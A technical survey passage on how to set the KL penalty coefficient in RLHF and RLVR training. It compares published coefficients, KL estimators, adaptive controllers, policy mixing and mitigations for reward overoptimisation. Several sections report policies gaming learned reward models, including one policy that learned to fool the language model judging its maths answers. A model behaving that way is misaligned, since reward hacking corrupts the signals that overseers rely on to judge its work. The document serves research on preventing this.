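For a given developer, β changes little with policy size. OpenAI used the same value across a 135-fold range of model sizes. DeepSeek used 0.001 for both R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, and a similar run on a 32-billion-parameter model. Meta's values differ by a factor of two, and Tülu 3's by a factor of 1.4 if the model card is right. Coefficients differ much more between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained against learned reward models in 2022, and their coefficients differ by a factor of 20.

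β may be stable across each developer's models because it transfers well across sizes, but the stability is equally consistent with developers reusing a value that worked and never testing another. Published values also come from models that developers thought good enough to release. A developer would presumably change a reused β that ruined a large run before publishing, but might not notice one that lost a few percent of the possible gain. The table is therefore some evidence that reusing β across sizes need not be disastrous, but very little evidence that the loss from reusing it is small.

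Some of the apparent differences between developers' coefficients come from differences in reward units. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model was trained with a β of 0.05 and a reward of 10 points for a correct answer. With a reward of 1 point, the same trade-off would need a β of 0.005. R1-Zero was trained with GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so its β of 0.001 has to be multiplied by that standard deviation to convert it to the original reward units. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the converted β is at most 0.0005. Ignoring the different placement of the penalty, the Tülu 3 model's penalty was therefore at least 10 times as strong as R1-Zero's, whereas the published coefficients differ by a factor of 50.

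A coefficient may not carry over even between two models from the same developer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* still uses GRPO but subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 or 1, a β of 0.001 would therefore make the KL penalty at least twice as strong, relative to the reward, as it was for R1-Zero.

DeepSeek also changed how it estimates the KL divergence. Let ρ be the probability that the reference policy gives to a sampled token, divided by the probability that the current policy gives it. The simplest estimate of the divergence is −log ρ, known as K1. GRPO normally uses

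$$\rho-\log\rho-1$$

which is known as K3. Both have the right average when the tokens come from the current policy, but K3 is never negative. The trouble comes when K3 is a term in the loss, because differentiating it token by token does not give the gradient of the KL divergence. If the reference policy thinks a token far more likely than the current policy does, ρ is very large, and that one token can dominate the update. For V3.2, DeepSeek corrected this by weighting each estimate by the ratio between the current policy's probability and that of the policy that wrote the response.

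*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tests how much the choice of KL estimator and its placement matter. It describes runs that trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same maths problems for 150 steps, all with a β of 0.1. Putting K1 in the reward gave the best results on the maths test, while adding K3 to both the reward and the loss worked best on other tasks. Both did better than K3 in the loss alone, the usual arrangement in GRPO. Because results differed even at the same β, a published coefficient is of limited use unless the developer also states the estimator and where it is applied.

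### Why the penalty is often weak when rewards are verifiable

DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 is typical of recent research with verifiable rewards. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) used it for maths, search and logic puzzles, while *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) used no KL penalty. Researchers often copy such values from earlier work, so their popularity is not independent evidence that they are optimal.

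A weak penalty makes sense mainly because a sound check on the final answer, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy drifts, so the KL penalty has less to protect against.

Another reason is that reasoning models need to change a great deal in ways that the reward does not measure directly. In a pass-or-fail task, raising the pass rate from p to q takes at least

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

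nats. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, which by this formula requires only about 1 nat. But the policy also learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, and that probably took far more than 1 nat. A strong penalty would have discouraged the longer reasoning that made the higher accuracy possible. *DeepSeek-R1* makes a related point about PPO, whose summed penalty may discourage long answers.

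DeepSeek also weakened the penalty by replacing the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, a change that the coefficient does not reflect. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so the penalty applied to drift within each of 26 intervals, not to total drift from the starting model. The β of 0.001 therefore does not correspond to any KL budget measured from the starting model.

Memory and compute also affect the choice of β. With a β of zero, developers don't need to keep a reference model in memory or run it on every response. *iGRPO* (2026), which describes a method for training a model to improve on its own drafts, compared coefficients between 0 and 0.001 and chose zero to reduce this overhead.

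Even without a KL penalty, PPO and GRPO slow the policy's drift by limiting each update. For V3.2, DeepSeek also discarded responses with below-average rewards once the policy had moved too far from the version that generated them. Neither measure limits how far the policy can eventually drift.

Direct comparisons mostly favour weak penalties, by modest margins. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a β of 0.001 with GRPO's original default of 0.04. The lower value did better on three of four measures, including image classification (56.3 against 53.9), and slightly worse on the fourth (57.2 against 57.8). With the higher value, the model wrote long and often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps before recovering. In the *SuperHF* runs, by contrast, training became unstable when the penalty was too weak. If the satellite runs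 used the usual K3 estimate in the loss, its occasional very large gradients could explain the instability at the higher value, because they grow in proportion to β. Nobody has tested this explanation on those runs.

A weak KL penalty can hurt performance even when the reward is verifiable. In *Where to Look* (2026), the task is to move through a scene until a target viewpoint comes into view. A model fine-tuned on examples succeeded 24.8% of the time. After GRPO, its success rate fell to 15.0% with a β of 0.05 and 9.4% with a β of 0.01. The model also became worse at judging when to stop. The GRPO training was single-turn, so even an accurately computed reward may have been a poor guide to success over a whole sequence of moves.

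Tülu 3's developers saw a milder version of the same problem. On the 8-billion-parameter model, lower coefficients led to more drift, which usually went with a lower average score across all benchmarks. Some runs reached 89.4% on the school maths test GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the released model, but tended to do worse on other tests. The best β therefore depended on whether the aim was only to do well at maths or also to keep the model's other abilities.

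The starting model also affected KL. Reinforcement learning from a weaker model, taken before the DPO stage, eventually reached the same verifiable reward as training from the model after DPO. But it reached a higher KL divergence at the same β, which is expected if the weaker policy had to change more. A KL budget based on a stronger starting model could therefore be too small for a weaker one, even when both have the same size and reward.

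### Learned rewards in DeepSeek's training

None of this justifies using a coefficient of 0.001 with a learned reward model. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it found that policies exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes more compute.

DeepSeek needed learned reward models for helpfulness and safety because no simple check can measure them. It used these models in the second reinforcement learning stage of R1, which lasted 1,700 steps, but included the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, training for longer against them may lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek kept most of the settings from the first stage, probably including the β of 0.001, and relied on the limited number of steps to prevent overoptimisation.

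For V3.2, DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation in a single stage, with a language model scoring the general tasks against written criteria. It found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work best for mathematics. It does not publish the strength it used for the tasks scored by a model, which is the figure a developer using a learned reward model would most need. R1's 0.001 is not a safe substitute, because DeepSeek limited R1's training on learned rewards to 400 steps, and a run that optimises a learned reward from start to finish has no such limit.

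## Ways to set the penalty on a large run without a full sweep

A developer can get more information from one large run, or tune on a small policy and carry over something more likely to transfer than β, instead of copying a published coefficient or running a full sweep. Most of these methods still need gold evaluations of the large policy.

### One run with checkpoints

The simplest method is to train once with a weak penalty or none, save checkpoints as the policy drifts, and keep the one with the highest gold reward. It relies on Gao and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty has the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier. That finding came from runs that varied only the penalty, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. If it holds, the checkpoints of one run with no penalty can replace a sweep over β, because that run passes through every KL divergence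 at which a penalised run would have settled.

At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy reward but not higher gold reward. Proxy reward was probably higher because the penalty discouraged changes that increased the divergence without increasing the proxy score. A developer who compared runs by proxy reward at equal divergence would therefore wrongly conclude that the penalty had improved gold reward.

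The checkpoints can be far apart because the fitted gold reward curve is flat near its peak. If a developer saves one each time the KL divergence doubles, the nearest checkpoint will be within a factor of 1.4 of the best divergence, where the formula puts the gain less than 2% below its peak. Seven checkpoints cover the range from 1 to 64 nats. The run has to continue past the peak so the developer can see that gold reward has started to fall, and reaching twice the best divergence takes about 40% more steps than reaching the peak.

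Two early checkpoints may also be enough to predict where gold reward peaks. The formula R = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL, has two unknown coefficients, a and b, so two measurements of the gain R determine them. Suppose gold reward has risen by 1.445 at 4 nats and by 1.682 at 9 nats. Dividing these gains by d, which is 2 and 3, gives 0.723 and 0.561. Then b is (0.723 − 0.561)/log 1.5, or 0.40, and a is 1.0, which puts the peak at 20 nats. If the second measurement were 3% too low, the predicted peak would be 14 nats. Stopping there would lose only about 1% of the gain, so even a rough prediction is useful, provided the formula holds for the new policy.

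It is less clear how far to trust the equivalence with early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend on other training settings. Lambert argues instead, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, though the policy may need more steps to reach that divergence. If so, a run without a penalty would underestimate what a penalised run could achieve and put the best budget too low.

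Later experiments also suggest that gold reward depends on how the policy moves away from the starting model, not only on how far. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. They got better results from periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy than from a fixed penalty. With a policy of 1 billion parameters, gradually lowering β also beat a fixed β, though it did not match the replacements. If gold reward depended only on KL divergence from the starting model, every schedule would follow the same curve and none could raise its peak. However, a schedule could still look better by ending closer to that peak, so the decisive comparison is between each method's best checkpoint.

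Ackermann and colleagues explain their results by the sharpness of the optimum. A score is more likely to be wrong where a small change in the response changes it a lot. Their proof assumes continuous actions, which text does not have, but in one of their runs, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the language model judging its maths answers, and the size of the policy gradient rose as true accuracy collapsed. Most training code can easily record the gradient's size, so a developer could use a sudden rise to choose which checkpoints to evaluate first.

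A curve measured with one training method does not apply to another. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties of several strengths with a method that keeps the policy near the kinds of response the reward model was trained on. Under the KL penalties, gold reward began to fall at divergences where the new method still avoided overoptimisation. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, which covers only changes in β.

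Training can become unstable when the penalty is weak, as it did in the *SuperHF* runs, and a run that collapses gives only part of the curve. Also, if the learning rate falls to zero over the whole run, a checkpoint from the middle has missed the small final updates that a shorter run would have had. Keeping the checkpoint that scored well is safest, since a new run with a β chosen to stop at the same KL divergence may not reproduce it.

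The measured peak may be reusable if the developer later collects comparisons from the new policy and retrains the reward model. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies if a and b stay the same in each of k rounds and the distances √KL add up:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

Here d is the total distance over all rounds. The best total distance for k rounds is k times the best distance for one, so each round should use the same KL budget, measured from the policy at the start of that round. With a budget of 20 nats per round, two rounds would end 80 nats from the original model, because KL grows with the square of distance. The paper does not test this, and the assumption that a and b stay constant may fail as the policy improves.

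### Adjusting β during training

A developer who already has a KL budget can let a controller find the β that achieves it, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some of their experiments. After each batch, their controller compares the measured divergence KL_t with the target K and changes β in proportion to the relative error:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-K}{K},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

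The clip function limits the error to 20% in either direction. With a target of 8 nats, the value used in one of the paper's tests, and a current β of 0.1, a policy at 12 nats has a relative error of 0.5. The controller cuts this to 0.2 and raises β by 2%, to 0.102. If the next batch measures 8.8 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%, to 0.103. When the divergence is below 8 nats, β falls and the policy can drift more freely.

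*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes β as the Lagrange multiplier that enforces a limit on drift. The controller adjusts β during training to meet that limit, so the developer chooses the limit instead of β.

The controller removes the need to correct β for reward scale by hand. If a new reward model's scores are twice as widely spread, the policy drifts past the target and the controller raises β until it has roughly doubled. The controller will reach the KL budget whether or not it is well chosen, so the method assumes that the old budget is still good. That assumption is reasonable for a moderately larger policy but weaker for a new reward model.

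The original settings also make the controller slow. Since β can change by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes 35 updates and a tenfold change takes about 115. This was fast enough for Ziegler and colleagues, whose style experiments used 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, or nearly 2,000 updates. But Tülu 3's reinforcement learning at 405 billion parameters lasted only 75 steps. β could change by a factor of only about 4.5 in a run that short, so a bad starting value would affect most of it.

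The policy can also overshoot the KL target. The KL divergence starts at zero, so the controller lowers β by 2% per update until the policy first reaches the target. If that takes 100 updates, β will have fallen to 13% of its starting value, and raising it again will take about another 100, during which the policy can drift well past the target. Holding β fixed until the policy first nears the target would avoid this, and saved checkpoints limit the damage.

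In his lecture, Lambert traces controllers from the original 2017 version of PPO, which doubled or halved β when the divergence was too far from its target, to later designs that also respond to accumulated error and the speed of change. Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty. TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its controller, and Ai2's open-instruct code uses a fixed β of 0.05. But many recent recipes use verifiable rewards, so this change is weak evidence against using controllers with learned rewards.

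### Mixing the trained and reference policies

After one full-size run, it is possible to approximate policies trained with other coefficients without training them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the formula for the optimal policy, in which each response's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by exp(r/β). Dividing β by a number λ raises that multiplier to the power λ. The multiplier is proportional to the ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy, so

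$$\pi^{*}_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left[\frac{\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

No reward model appears in this expression. But turning the right-hand side into probabilities requires a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, so Liu and colleagues apply the same idea one token at a time. A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If h is the trained policy's list of logits and h_ref the reference policy's, the mixture samples the next token from

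$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda h+(1-\lambda)h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference policy and setting it to 1 gives the trained policy. A λ of 0.5 approximates a policy trained with twice the β, and a λ of 2 approximates one trained with half the β. The developer generates responses at several values of λ, measures their gold reward, and picks the λ with the highest reward.

To check the approximation, Liu and colleagues trained a summarisation policy with a β of 0.1, used mixing to imitate coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained separate policies with those coefficients. A larger language model, PaLM 2, compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained policies performed similarly, even at λ values above 1, where mixing extrapolates beyond the trained policy. Both indicated that a β of 0.1 was too strong a penalty. In another case, mixing correctly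 indicated that the penalty was too weak. This evidence that mixtures match retrained policies comes from small T5 models, with fewer than a billion parameters.

Mixing doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, because both models must run for every token. Generating a few thousand evaluation responses this way takes little compute compared with another training run. The extra compute is more of a problem for a deployed model, so Liu and colleagues suggest using mixing to find promising coefficients and then retraining only with those. Averaging the weights of the two models avoids the extra time and memory but performed worse.

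Mixing token by token introduces an error even when training is perfect. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to start a response with token A or token B. Every response after A has exp(r/β) = 3, while half the responses after B have a value of 1 and half have 5, so both averages are 3. The trained policy then gives A and B equal probability, and so does every mixture of it with the reference policy. Retraining with half the β would square the values, giving an average of 9 after A and 13 after B. The new optimal policy would start with B 59% of the time. At λ above 1, mixing therefore undervalues tokens that have a small chance of leading to a very high score. With a learned reward model, very high scores are often mistaken, so mixing could make a low β look safer than it is.

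A second error arises when the original run stopped early, because the formula assumes that the trained policy is the optimum for its β. For example, a run with σ = 1 and β = 0.05 might stop at 20 nats, although its optimum is at 200. In the Gaussian case, KL divergence grows with the square of λ, so λ = 0.5 gives a policy at about 5 nats. But β/λ is 0.1, and the optimum for that coefficient is at 50 nats. Measuring the mixture's KL divergence and using it as a budget is safer than retraining with β/λ.

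Large values of λ also damage the text. When a model rewrote lists of arguments as prose, Liu and colleagues found fewer invented claims at a λ of 2, but at 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and produced stray characters.

Whether a given λ helps may depend on the policy's size. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained four policies with DPO, then mixed each with its reference policy at a λ of 2. The table gives scores before and after mixing on three benchmarks judged by a language model. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

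| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 8.4 → 4.5 | 15.6 → 9.9 | 7.49 → 7.09 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 11.4 → 4.5 | 11.6 → 19.8 | 6.98 → 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 25.2 → 36.5 | 45.5 → 58.0 | 8.21 → 8.59 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20.2 → 28.6 | 26.2 → 36.3 | 7.66 → 7.74 |

The two larger policies improved on every benchmark, while the smaller ones mostly got worse. A developer who tried a λ of 2 on a small policy and rejected it would have missed a large gain at 7 or 8 billion parameters. After mixing, the two small policies have identical AlpacaEval 2 scores to two decimal places on two versions of the measure, so one pair of scores may have been copied by mistake. But their MT-Bench scores also fell. Zhu and colleagues did not retrain the policies with half the β. The small policies may have needed the stronger penalty,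 or mixing may work badly for them.

They also train an ordinary model to imitate the mixture, which avoids both the decoding cost and a second reinforcement learning run. This took only 200 steps with batches of 16, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a version of it that had received 3,800 GPU-hours of further training. The imitating model solved 41% of the problems in the AIME 2024 competition at a λ of 1.5 and 30% at a λ of 10, compared with 37.5% for the further-trained model. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain at 1.5 may be noise, but the loss at 10 is larger.

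*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies the mixing formula during DPO training. For each pair of responses, the method estimates how well the policy would separate the preferred response from the rejected one if β were slightly higher or lower, then moves β in the direction that separates them better. DPO already computes the policy and reference logits needed for these estimates, so the method requires no extra passes through either model. The method did better than DPO with a fixed β on general chat benchmarks. The developer still has to choose a starting β and the size of the adjustment, and better separation on the training pairs does not guarantee that the KL divergence will be near the value where gold reward peaks.

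### Scaling rules for width and depth

In pretraining, developers can often reuse a small model's learning rate on a larger one by changing how the network's settings scale with its size. The best-known scheme is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. As a network gets wider, with more units in each layer, μP keeps the size of each unit's activity roughly constant, and also how much one update changes it. A unit in a hidden layer adds up inputs from all n units in the layer before. If every weight moved by the same amount at any width, the changes could add up to a total proportional to n, so μP divides the learning rate for these weights by n. When width grows from 1,024 to 8,192, for example, their learning rate falls by a factor of eight. The embedding layer's learning rate stays the same because that layer only looks up a list of numbers for each token, without summing over the width.

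Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that distinguish μP from the standard scheme and found that the embedding layer's higher learning rate accounts for nearly all of μP's benefit.

CompleteP extends the idea to depth. Each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total, so CompleteP shrinks these contributions as the number of blocks grows. One version divides each contribution by four when the network is four times as deep. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) add rules for batch size and training length in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*. They tuned a model of 50 million parameters and reused its settings in a run with about 600 times the compute. Learning rates needed an adjustment to transfer to longer runs. Their rule halves the learning rate when the amount of data quadruples at the same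 batch size.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is recent and mixed. In *CompleteP for RL*, Lee, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained agents for robotics and control. Compared with a scheme that suppresses changes to a network's internal representations, CompleteP made learning more efficient and made settings that worked for small networks more reliable on larger ones. In *Scaling Limits of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained networks of different widths to balance a pole on a cart. The scheme that encourages such changes reached the highest peak score but diverged catastrophically at large widths. Its peak was 79.6 out of a possible 500, so even the best network had not learned the task well. The agents in *CompleteP for RL* learned from scratch, without a pretrained reference policy to stay close to, so the result is not direct evidence about β.

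A rule for learning rates could not determine β, because the learning rate controls only how fast a policy moves, not where it would eventually stop, which depends on β. In the Gaussian case, the optimum depends on σ and β but not on the width or the learning rate. The rules that Mlodozeniec and colleagues list cover learning rates, initial weights, weight decay and the optimiser's constants, but not a KL coefficient. Weight decay needs a rule because it acts on individual weights, whose number and typical size change with width. The reward and the KL divergence depend only on the responses and their probabilities, so widening the network is not in itself a reason to rescale β. β would need rescaling only if σ or the best KL budget changed.

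Scaling rules such as μP might still help when runs stop early, because the final KL divergence then depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps. If a rule made policies of different sizes drift from their starting models at the same speed, they would reach the same KL budget in the same number of steps. Nobody seems to have tested this in RLHF. Also, the theory behind μP describes networks that start from random weights, whereas RLHF starts from a pretrained model, often one trained without μP.

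### Cheaper searches on small models

A more direct approach is to search over all the settings at once, mostly on a small model. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method that varies both the size of the model and the length of each trial:

- A statistical model predicts accuracy from the trials so far and picks the settings and trial length with the largest expected improvement per hour.
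- The trial trains a small model of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters from the same family as the large one. Promising settings later get longer trials, which resume from a saved checkpoint.
- A trial ends early if the KL divergence rises by more than 15% per step, or the reward falls by more than 10% per step, for five steps in a row. It also ends if the reward stays at zero.
- The large model then trains with the best settings.

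When tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, the new method took an average of 0.59 hours per trial, compared with 8.8 hours for random search on the model itself. A 48-hour search could therefore fit about 80 trials instead of five. Average accuracy on four tests of maths and general knowledge was 79.7% with the new method, 77.6% with random search and 75.9% with the default settings. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the largest trained, accuracy rose from 81.2% with the defaults to 82.9% with the new method.

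The search includes β values from 0.0005 to 0.005, but in separate tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, β was the only setting with no clear effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that settings with a small effect, such as β, are more transferable than influential ones such as the learning rate. This is correct by the definition of transfer loss, since reusing a value causes no loss if every value works equally well. But it doesn't imply that β would transfer in runs where it does affect accuracy.

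The lack of an effect is unsurprising, because all the tasks had verifiable rewards and every penalty tested was weak. The training used GRPO, where even a β of 0.005 puts the Gaussian optimum at 20,000 nats, and averaging the penalty over tokens weakened it further.

The evidence that small models rank settings correctly is also thin. Chen and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model with the same five random combinations of settings. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90, which means they differed only by one swap between neighbours. Random rankings would agree at least that well about 4% of the time. The combinations differed in several settings at once, so the agreement may mostly reflect the learning rate. Even the learning rate did not always transfer, as values above 5 × 10⁻⁶ sometimes looked good on the small model but caused the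 large one to overfit.

The method might still suit RLHF with some changes. The search would need to cover much stronger penalties and to judge each trial by gold reward, which is expensive for 80 trials if people provide the labels. The rule for ending trials early would also have to ignore the start of training. Otherwise it would end healthy runs, because a KL divergence that grows with the square of the number of steps rises by more than 15% per step for roughly the first 13 steps. The search should also carry over the KL divergence at which the small policy did best instead of its β, because σ may differ between the two policies. Chen and colleagues caution that the best settings may differ for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where rewards are more subjective. Developers most often need a learned reward model for these tasks.

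## Whether less sensitive mitigations save compute

Researchers who propose new ways to reduce overoptimisation often say that their methods need less tuning than the KL penalty. If so, a developer could skip a sweep over β on a large policy and save the compute. The argument has five premises:

1. The best KL coefficient changes so much that developers must retune it for the full-size policy.
2. Retuning it takes several full-size runs.
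3. When its settings are wrong, the new method loses less than the KL penalty does, over a comparable range of settings.
4. The new method's own settings transfer to the full-size policy.
5. Its extra cost per run is smaller than the cost of the runs it saves.

In published experiments, the mitigations usually add little compute per run. There is much less evidence that their own settings transfer, and the KL penalty may not need the sweep they are meant to avoid.

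### How many runs the KL penalty needs

The argument applies mainly to learned rewards, since developers who drop the KL penalty for verifiable rewards have no coefficient to sweep. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as large models trained without the penalty, although the developers of Kimi K2 kept it.

With learned rewards, β clearly matters. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF lengthens responses, names β and the batch size as the most important settings for getting PPO to converge stably. But a β carried over from another setup can still be suitable. By the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward, setting β 25% above its best value loses about 2% of the gain, and setting it to twice the best value loses about 15%.

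Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide some evidence for retuning. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts using Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. After trying six values of β from 0 to 0.2, they used 0.01 for a Pythia policy of 1 billion parameters and 0.1 for a Qwen2.5 policy of 1.5 billion. The difference in size is probably too small to explain the difference in β. The policies also came from different model families, trained for different numbers of steps, and had different reward models, whose scores may have had different spreads. They tested no values between 0.01 and 0.1, so the best values for the two policies may differ by much less than tenfold.

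Even a developer who has to retune β may not need several complete runs. They can save checkpoints from one run, mix the trained and reference policies, or shorten the runs in the sweep. Ivison and colleagues raised the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 512, which cut a run from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average benchmark score from 61.7 to 61.1. Four fast runs to choose β and one slow run to use it would take 108 hours, compared with 240 for four slow runs. This assumes that the best β is the same in both kinds of run, which it may not be, because the larger batches train the policy partly on responses from a slightly older version of itself.

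### Whether the alternatives tolerate a wrong setting better

How sensitive a method looks depends on how its settings are defined. If developers set s = β² instead of β, doubling s would raise β by only 41%, so the penalty would seem more robust even though training would be the same. A fair comparison should measure how much gold reward falls over the range in which the best setting varies between policies or reward models. Even if a method's gold reward changes slowly with its setting, it can lose a lot in transfer when the best setting shifts far.

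The method that Ono and colleagues propose, SignCert-PO, targets one kind of reward model error. In Dr.GRPO, a response's advantage is its score minus the average for its group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error that flips the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction. Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of features from their last layer. The smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign for response j is

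$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert f_j-\bar f\rVert}$$

where A_j is the advantage, f_j is the response's list of features and f̄ is the group's average. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. It sets ε separately for each batch, so that a chosen fraction q of the responses have a Δ below it.

For example, suppose ε is 0.15 and two responses each have features at a distance of 2 from the average. An advantage of 0.6 gives the first response a Δ of 0.3, so the method halves the advantage to 0.3. An advantage of 0.2 gives the second a Δ of 0.1, so the method multiplies the advantage by −0.5, which turns it into −0.1. The method thus shrinks advantages that a modest reward model error could reverse, and flips the sign of those most easily reversed.

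An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's summary above a human-written one 15.7% of the time before reinforcement learning, 21.0% after training with the KL penalty alone, and 60.0% after training with SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO was also far ahead with two other judges, GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma 3, although the win rates differed.

Most of that gap comes from when training stopped. The policy trained with the KL penalty alone reached 55.8% at its best checkpoint before it collapsed, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. A developer who kept that checkpoint would have trailed SignCert-PO by about 6 points instead of 39.

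The KL baseline also seems weaker than it could have been. Ackermann and colleagues used the same task, policy size, training algorithm and gold reward model, but searched β between 0.03 and 0.08, a range the other search skipped. They reached 62.2% with a fixed penalty. They also trained their reward model on more than twice as many comparisons, which probably explains part of the difference.

Results on AlpacaFarm, a second benchmark that covers general instructions, also suggest weak tuning. Training with the KL penalty lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score from 37.8% to 26.9%. Unless training is unstable, a large enough β keeps a policy near its starting point, so a search that included high enough values should have found one that did about as well as no training.

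Ono and colleagues tested sensitivity to β directly by comparing the two methods at coefficients of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. SignCert-PO did better at the upper two, but gold reward collapsed under both methods at 0.001. They conclude that SignCert-PO widens the range of workable coefficients without removing the need for a penalty. The comparison isn't quite equal even at the same β, because SignCert-PO shrinks most advantages, which makes the penalty stronger relative to the reward. However, a stronger penalty alone did not match SignCert-PO's peak gold reward in a separate sweep.

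Gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and colleagues propose, replaces the KL penalty altogether. If J is the expected proxy reward and ∇J its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, training maximises

$$J-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^{2}$$

where γ sets the strength. This favours policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly, which Ackermann and colleagues associate with fewer reward model errors. In each update, the code computes the gradient, moves the weights a small step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the step size, gives the correction to apply.

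The KL baseline had a proper search here, with five values of β for the policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and two for the policy of 3 billion. On AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty 18.5% to 16.9% at 0.5 billion parameters, 29.2% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion and 59.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion.

It also seems to tolerate a wrong setting well. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy that started with a win rate of 17.8% reached 48.7% with a γ of 0.0003, 58.4% with 0.001, 55.5% with 0.003 and 47.6% with 0.01. The lowest and highest γ differ by a factor of 33, yet both gave about three quarters of the best gain. By the idealised formula for the KL penalty, halving the best β keeps 61% of the gain and quadrupling it keeps 60%, although those two values differ by only a factor of eight. The comparison is between single runs and a formula,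 so it is suggestive at best. The highest win rate here, 58.4%, was also below the 62.2% that the tuned KL penalty reached on the same task.

Reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, raised the 62.2% win rate to 78.1%. They raised the win rate from 68.5% to 76.4% with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, but made little difference with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy (82.5% and 82.0%). These are the best results after tuning both methods, so they don't show how much worse either method performs when β is poorly chosen.

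The same problem affects *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025), which trains a value model in advance instead of a reward model and uses policies of up to 8 billion parameters. Its method beat the baseline with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The method may be robust to β, but the result would look the same if β made little difference to any method in this range.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues proposed training an ensemble of reward models and lowering a response's score when the models score it differently. According to Ono and colleagues, this reduced overoptimisation in tests with a gold reward model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploit errors that all the reward models share.

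In the newer results, ensembles did poorly on summarization. With an ensemble of three, the 1-billion-parameter policy had a final win rate of 6.1%, well below its starting point, and larger reward models did not improve it (5.9%). One of the policy's summaries mostly repeated the word "help". On AlpacaFarm, the ensemble did better than the KL penalty alone, with 38.3% against 26.9% at 1.5 billion parameters and 46.9% against 42.3% at 3 billion. Ono and colleagues list the values they tried for the other methods but none for the ensemble's disagreement penalty, so the ensemble may have had less tuning.

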